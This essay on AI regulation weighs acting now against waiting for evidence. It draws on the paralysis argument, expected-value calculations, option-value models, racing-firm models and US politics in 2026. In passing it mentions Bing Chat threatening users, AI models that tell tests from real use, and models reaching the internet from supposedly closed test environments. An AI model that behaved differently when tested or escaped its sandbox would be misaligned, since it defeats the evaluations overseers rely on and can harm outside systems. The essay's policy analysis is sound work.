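Some people working on the long-run future have given advice similar to the medical maxim "first do no harm". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord advised people worried about human extinction not to regulate prematurely. He thought regulation could be very useful at the right time, but that people did not yet know how to do it well and that pushing for badly designed rules would be a major mistake. How much weight this advice deserves depends on how much people know, and they have learned a good deal about AI since 2020.

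In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky gave similar advice to readers who had just been persuaded that this could be the most important century in history. He asked them not to rush to "do something" and then move on, a warning against both action bias and single-action bias. He advised them to take whatever "robustly good actions" they could, and otherwise to prepare to act later by learning about AI or moving into a relevant career.

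It is hard to find actions that are robustly good. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he thought anyone confident of improving the very long run was wrong. He also thought there was much more useful safety work to do than five years earlier, because researchers could now study capable AI models directly. His advice to prepare made most sense when there was little else to do, and it makes less sense for someone who already has the skills for a well-defined project.

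*The Paralysis Argument*, by the Oxford philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, sets out a deeper problem with "first do no harm" as a strict rule. The paper targets the common view that the moral reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons to provide an equal benefit or prevent an equal harm. Many philosophers defend this view as a moral principle, while psychologists who study omission bias tend to treat it as an error.

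The argument begins with a trivial act, such as driving to a shop. The drive delays other drivers by a few seconds, and small delays can change when couples conceive and therefore which children they have. Those children affect many other people, so over the centuries the drive will probably lead to a great many deaths and injuries that would not otherwise have happened. It will also prevent about as many. If doing harm counts for more than preventing it, the benefits don't make up for the harms, and the driver should have stayed at home. Staying at home has long-run effects too, but on this view the person who stays merely allows them. It follows that people should do as little as possible, which is absurd.

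One reply is that people are responsible only for harms they can foresee. The driver can't foresee any particular death, but after reading the argument, the driver can foresee that some deaths will happen. Another reply is that most of the harms happen through other people's free choices, which may reduce the driver's responsibility. This second reply doesn't cover deaths from illness or accidents.

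A more promising reply is that the drive doesn't make anyone's prospects worse, because it is as likely to help any given person as to hurt them. This works well for people who already exist, but it is harder to apply to people who would never have been born without the drive, because it is unclear what to compare their prospects with.

Mogensen and MacAskill prefer a different solution, suggesting that people should accept a very demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the long-run future. If an action's expected benefits are large enough, they can outweigh its harms even when harm counts for more than benefit, and the person is free to act.

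That escape works only if some actions are much more likely to help than to hurt, and Karnofsky doubts there are any. Suppose a project could do equal amounts of good or harm. If harm counts 1.5 times as much as benefit, the project must have more than a 60% chance of doing good to be allowed. If the chance is only 51%, counting harm even 5% more than benefit rules the project out. Someone who accepts Karnofsky's odds can't put much extra weight on harm without giving up almost all work aimed at the long-run future.

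The replies to the paralysis argument justify a trip to the shop better than they justify a safety grant, because a grant's harms, such as faster AI development or false reassurance, are often specific enough to foresee. But a funder who refused every project with a foreseeable chance of harm would fund almost nothing, and people could be harmed because the work wasn't done.

### Weighing rare but very large harms

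For most grants, weighing the expected benefit against the expected harm is better than banning anything that could do harm. Doctors do the same, despite the maxim "first do no harm". A surgeon cuts a patient open because the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. Absolute rules still make sense for some conduct, such as fraud or hiding a danger from the people exposed to it, because people too easily find reasons why their own case is an exception.

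Funders can't weigh good against harm properly if they look only at how often projects succeed. The philosophers Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea argue that if a few charitable projects do far more good than the rest, a few may also do far more harm. For example, a project might displace a better one that would have solved the problem, and so do as much harm as the better one would have done good. If 99 grants each do one unit of good and one does 150 units of harm, the funder has made the world worse even though 99% of its grants succeeded. A funder that doesn't track its worst grants wouldn't notice. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker admitted that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants very well, but said it was working on this.

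Suppose a team wants money to publish a set of tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. The funder thinks the tests have a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good, by helping companies notice a dangerous model before release. It also sees a 2% chance of 500 units of harm, because a reckless developer could use the tests to train a model in those abilities. The expected benefit is 7 units and the expected harm is 10, so the funder should refuse, even though the project is likely to help. If the chance of that harm were 1%, the expected harm would be 5 units and the funder should fund the project.

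Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 2% chance, so the funder should look for a version of the project whose value doesn't depend on the difference. The team could publish its methods but share the test questions only with trusted evaluators. If this cuts the benefit to 6 units and the chance of disaster to 0.2%, the expected benefit is 4.2 units and the expected harm is 1 unit. The project would then be worth funding even if the true chance of disaster were three times the funder's estimate.

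## How to judge a decision to wait

Postponing a law is also a decision, and it can do as much harm as passing a bad one. Both choices rest on poor evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report makes no policy recommendations.

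The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), put the dilemma slightly differently, warning that early measures might turn out to be unnecessary and that waiting might make it impossible to reduce the risk at all. Together, the two versions suggest asking which mistake would be harder to undo. A useless rule does much less damage if it lasts a year than if it lasts for decades, and a delay matters most when the harm is permanent.

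### Whether to wait for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments will neglect some risks if they demand strong evidence before regulating anything. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch.

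Casper and colleagues take their historical cases from tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain for drastic steps. Casper and colleagues print both statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI safety bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, who helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of delay as the company's head of research and later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

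The two cases that Casper and colleagues picked show that an industry with money at stake will ask for more evidence however much there is, so a legislator can learn very little from its request. The similar wording doesn't show that the risks are similar. The danger was real in both cases, but people have surely also asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be small.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by making them keep records. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals,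 including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess the risks, documenting shutdown procedures, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. Without such requirements, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

Some critics object that process regulation would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Its advocates reply that the leading companies have already promised to do much of what it would require, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers. Both replies are reasonable, but the advocates assume that the rules will work. New York City's law on hiring tools was largely process regulation, and it probably changed little.

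The legal scholar John McGinnis favours postponing rules until regulators know more. Officials who don't yet understand a technology may regulate the wrong part of it, and a rule written for this year's models may fit next year's badly. Companies that have paid to comply may defend the rule because it keeps out smaller competitors. These are good reasons to delay a detailed substantive rule, but weaker reasons to delay a reporting rule, because regulators won't necessarily learn more just by waiting.

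### A worked example

Suppose a rule would cost *C* = 10 and prevent harm of *H* = 100 if the danger is real, which has probability *p* = 0.3. The expected benefit is 30, so the rule is worth adopting on present evidence, but waiting a year could still be better.

If the danger is real, a share *d* of the harm happens during that year, so the expected loss from waiting is *p·d·H*. The gain depends on *q*, the probability that the year settles whether the danger is real. If it does, and there is no danger, the legislature avoids the cost of a needless rule. But a legislature that had adopted the rule at once could have repealed it on learning the same thing, and recovered a share *r* of the cost. The gain is therefore *q*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*C*. This is the option value of waiting, meaning what is gained by deferring a costly step until more is known. If the year settles nothing, the legislature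 adopts the rule anyway. Waiting wins only if

*p·d·H* < *q*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*C*

| Assumptions | Waiting wins if the share of harm that happens in the year is below |
|---|---|
| The year will settle the question, and repeal recovers nothing (*q* = 1, *r* = 0) | 23% |
| The year has an even chance of settling it, and repeal recovers nothing (*q* = 0.5, *r* = 0) | 12% |
| The year has an even chance of settling it, and repeal recovers 80% (*q* = 0.5, *r* = 0.8) | 2.3% |

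There is little reason to delay a rule that is easy to reverse, which supports sunset clauses as well as early action. Someone who defends a delay should be able to say what the legislature will learn by waiting and why it couldn't adopt the rule now and repeal it later.

The example leaves out several benefits of waiting. The legislature might learn how to write a better rule, as well as whether it needs one. Companies would also save a year of compliance costs.

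The calculation leaves out other things that favour acting. For example, it assumes that the legislature will still be able to pass the rule in a year, which John Coffee's account of financial reform gives reason to doubt. Suppose waiting a year is certain to settle the question and repeal recovers nothing, but there is a one-in-five chance that the legislature fails to pass a rule it by then knows it needs. The break-even share of harm then falls from 23% to under 7%. If the chance of passing the rule later is below about 74%, waiting is the worse choice even if no harm happens during the year.

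Better information can also arrive too late to use. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compare AI with a pandemic. Closing a border works best early, when officials know least about the disease, and may achieve nothing once the disease has spread. They argue that the case for strong intervention can therefore weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. This argument applies best to harms that spread quickly, such as a fault in one model that thousands of other systems use. It applies less to harms that build up slowly and that a later rule could still reduce.

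### What formal models add

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a fuller model of the same problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They assume that society learns about a new technology's dangers over time and that some of the damage is irreversible, and they find that society should usually adopt the technology gradually. If the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. In their model, the option value of waiting comes from delaying the use of the technology. People who invoke it to delay a rule need to explain why the rule would be harder to reverse than the technology's spread.

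In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best guaranteed result when a regulator doesn't know what a developer will privately learn about its technology. The policy they find resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which the developer works freely up to a hard limit and then has to stop. A regulator who is also learning can move the limit. Judging each policy by its worst case is cautious, and a regulator with good information might do better with a more flexible policy.

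Competition makes waiting more dangerous. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both indicated they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why such a pause is hard to arrange. In their model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm compares this risk with the percentage by which going further would raise its profits if its rival stood still. If another month of work would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues.

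When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by the time the risk matches that gain, because each knows that if it stops at that point, its rival will follow. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, it is possible that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. In a version where each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did, disaster is also certain if both think their rival is too likely never to stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can give each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

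Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how risky each step is, so neither firm in their model can learn anything by waiting. They also assume that the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it. Because the firms care only about their own profits, even the point at which they agree to stop may be too late for everyone else. The model can't be used to determine how long a government should wait for evidence. It does suggest that companies may not wait even if the government does, and that rules letting them verify one another's conduct could be useful before anyone agrees on a limit.

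Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which governments shouldn't postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if delay could have irreversible results. Other lawyers may dispute this reading of the law, and even if it is right, the principle doesn't determine which measure to adopt. A badly designed rule could also have effects that are hard to reverse, for instance by moving development to a country with weaker safeguards.

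### The reversal test

People may also wait because they are used to things as they are. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). When someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, the check is to ask whether it would be good to reduce it. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad should explain why the present level happens to be about right. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

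Applying the test to AI means asking an opponent of stricter US rules whether the existing ones should be looser. Most binding rules on frontier models in the United States are state laws, such as those of California and New York. An opponent who would repeal them passes the test, because they think the present rules are too strict. One who would keep those laws but add nothing needs to explain why the rules shouldn't change in either direction. Acceptable reasons include that changing the rules is itself burdensome, or that companies need time to comply with the ones they already have. But nobody chose the present combination of state laws and voluntary promises as the best level of strictness, so we have no reason to presume it is the best.

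The test is harder to use when the technology being regulated keeps changing. If the rules stay the same while models become more capable, the rules may protect people less. Two people who both want to "keep things as they are" could then disagree, because one wants to keep the same legal text and the other wants to keep the same level of safety.

### The US response since September 2026

In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. The demand followed the Hugging Face incident and public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The senators wrote that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

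House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections. The Senate had several AI bills, but Stanciuc found no timetable for voting on any of them (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Everett and Gold reported that by 29 September it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

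Johnson's stated reason was that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. This objection is compatible with AI being dangerous, but it supports waiting only if Johnson expects to learn how to write less burdensome rules. Otherwise, he would have the same objection next year. The objection also has little force against a light rule, such as one requiring companies to report serious incidents.

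President Trump went further, writing on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". In terms of the worked example, he was putting *p* close to zero. If *p* were 0.03, the rule's expected benefit would be 3 against a cost of 10, and the legislature should reject it on present evidence. Someone who holds that view has nothing to wait for, so it would be inaccurate to call Trump's position cautious or patient. He also argued that strict regulation would bankrupt the industry and that China would not hold its own companies back. Those reasons could be right even if the risk is real, and a critic should answer them separately.

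The administration has treated some AI risks as real, and one can consistently worry about hacking while rejecting the danger of an AI takeover. In June it issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord promising internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight. The vice president presented the accord as evidence that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

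The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the reference vague. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

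Congress had passed none of the main frontier AI bills by early December, but the proposals had become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models: a revised FRONTIER Act, which no longer overrides stronger state laws; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Only the SAFE draft has sponsors from both parties. Democrats will control Congress from January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

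None of this proves that Congress has omission bias or status quo bias. Johnson and Trump gave reasons that don't depend on a preference for inaction. Politicians may also have judged that voters wouldn't reward them for prevention, as Healy and Malhotra found with disaster spending.

### Acting while waiting

Legislators who are unsure about a strict rule can start with an investigation. After the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission reported within about four months, and NASA didn't fly another shuttle until 1988. Waiting for the commission was safe because the shuttles stayed on the ground. AI companies usually keep training and releasing models while others investigate, so an AI commission would need a short deadline or temporary limits on the riskiest work. It would also need the power to demand documents. Solender reported that Representative Ted Lieu has privately proposed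 a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders. Such a committee could help Congress write a better law, or it could let members put off a vote they would rather avoid.

Mandatory incident reporting costs less than most substantive rules and could supply evidence every year. But companies can report only what they notice, and OpenAI's leaders missed the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in. Protecting whistleblowers would help when someone inside a company notices an incident and managers ignore it.

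A trigger rule also settles the response in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes "if-then commitments", which require safeguards to be in place if a test finds, for example, clear evidence of a dangerous new ability. Until then, the main burden is designing and running the tests. Legislators may also find it easier to agree on a response before they know which company will have to comply.

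The test is the weak point, because it could miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling tests from real use. Legislators could instead use an event as the trigger, such as a model breaking into another company's systems. An event is easier to verify, but by then some harm has happened. It is also impossible to list every danger in advance. Kolt and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act allows changes to its list of high-risk systems without specifying what information would justify a change, and they don't think this is necessarily a defect. A sensible law could combine specific triggers with some discretion for the regulator.

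The regulator must also be ready when the trigger is met. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait far too long. Hiring evaluators and writing standards may take some of that time, which is a reason to fund that work before Congress agrees on the final rules.

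### Telling a purposeful wait from drift

A wait has a purpose if the people waiting can name the question they want answered, the date they will decide, and what would make them act sooner. The House recess had an end date, but Johnson didn't say what members would learn by then. The White House accord has dates for hiring auditors and setting standards, but doesn't specify what finding would lead the administration to support a law.

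For example, a committee considering a bill to require inspections of AI test environments could postpone it until 30 June and ask independent auditors to find out how often models have reached the internet from environments that were supposed to be closed. It could commit to an immediate vote if another model broke out and damaged an outside system. It should also say what happens if the auditors find no clear answer, because otherwise the easiest course on 30 June will be to wait again.

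Waiting a second time is sometimes right, but the decision should take into account what happened during the first wait. In the worked example, suppose a tenth of the harm would happen each year, the question has a 50% chance of being settled within a year, and repeal recovers nothing. The expected harm from waiting is 3 and the option value is 3.5, so waiting is slightly better. If the year passes without an answer, the question is probably harder than the legislature thought. Lowering the chance of settling it next year from 50% to 40% reduces the option value to 2.8, which is less than the expected harm of 3, so the legislature should adopt the rule.
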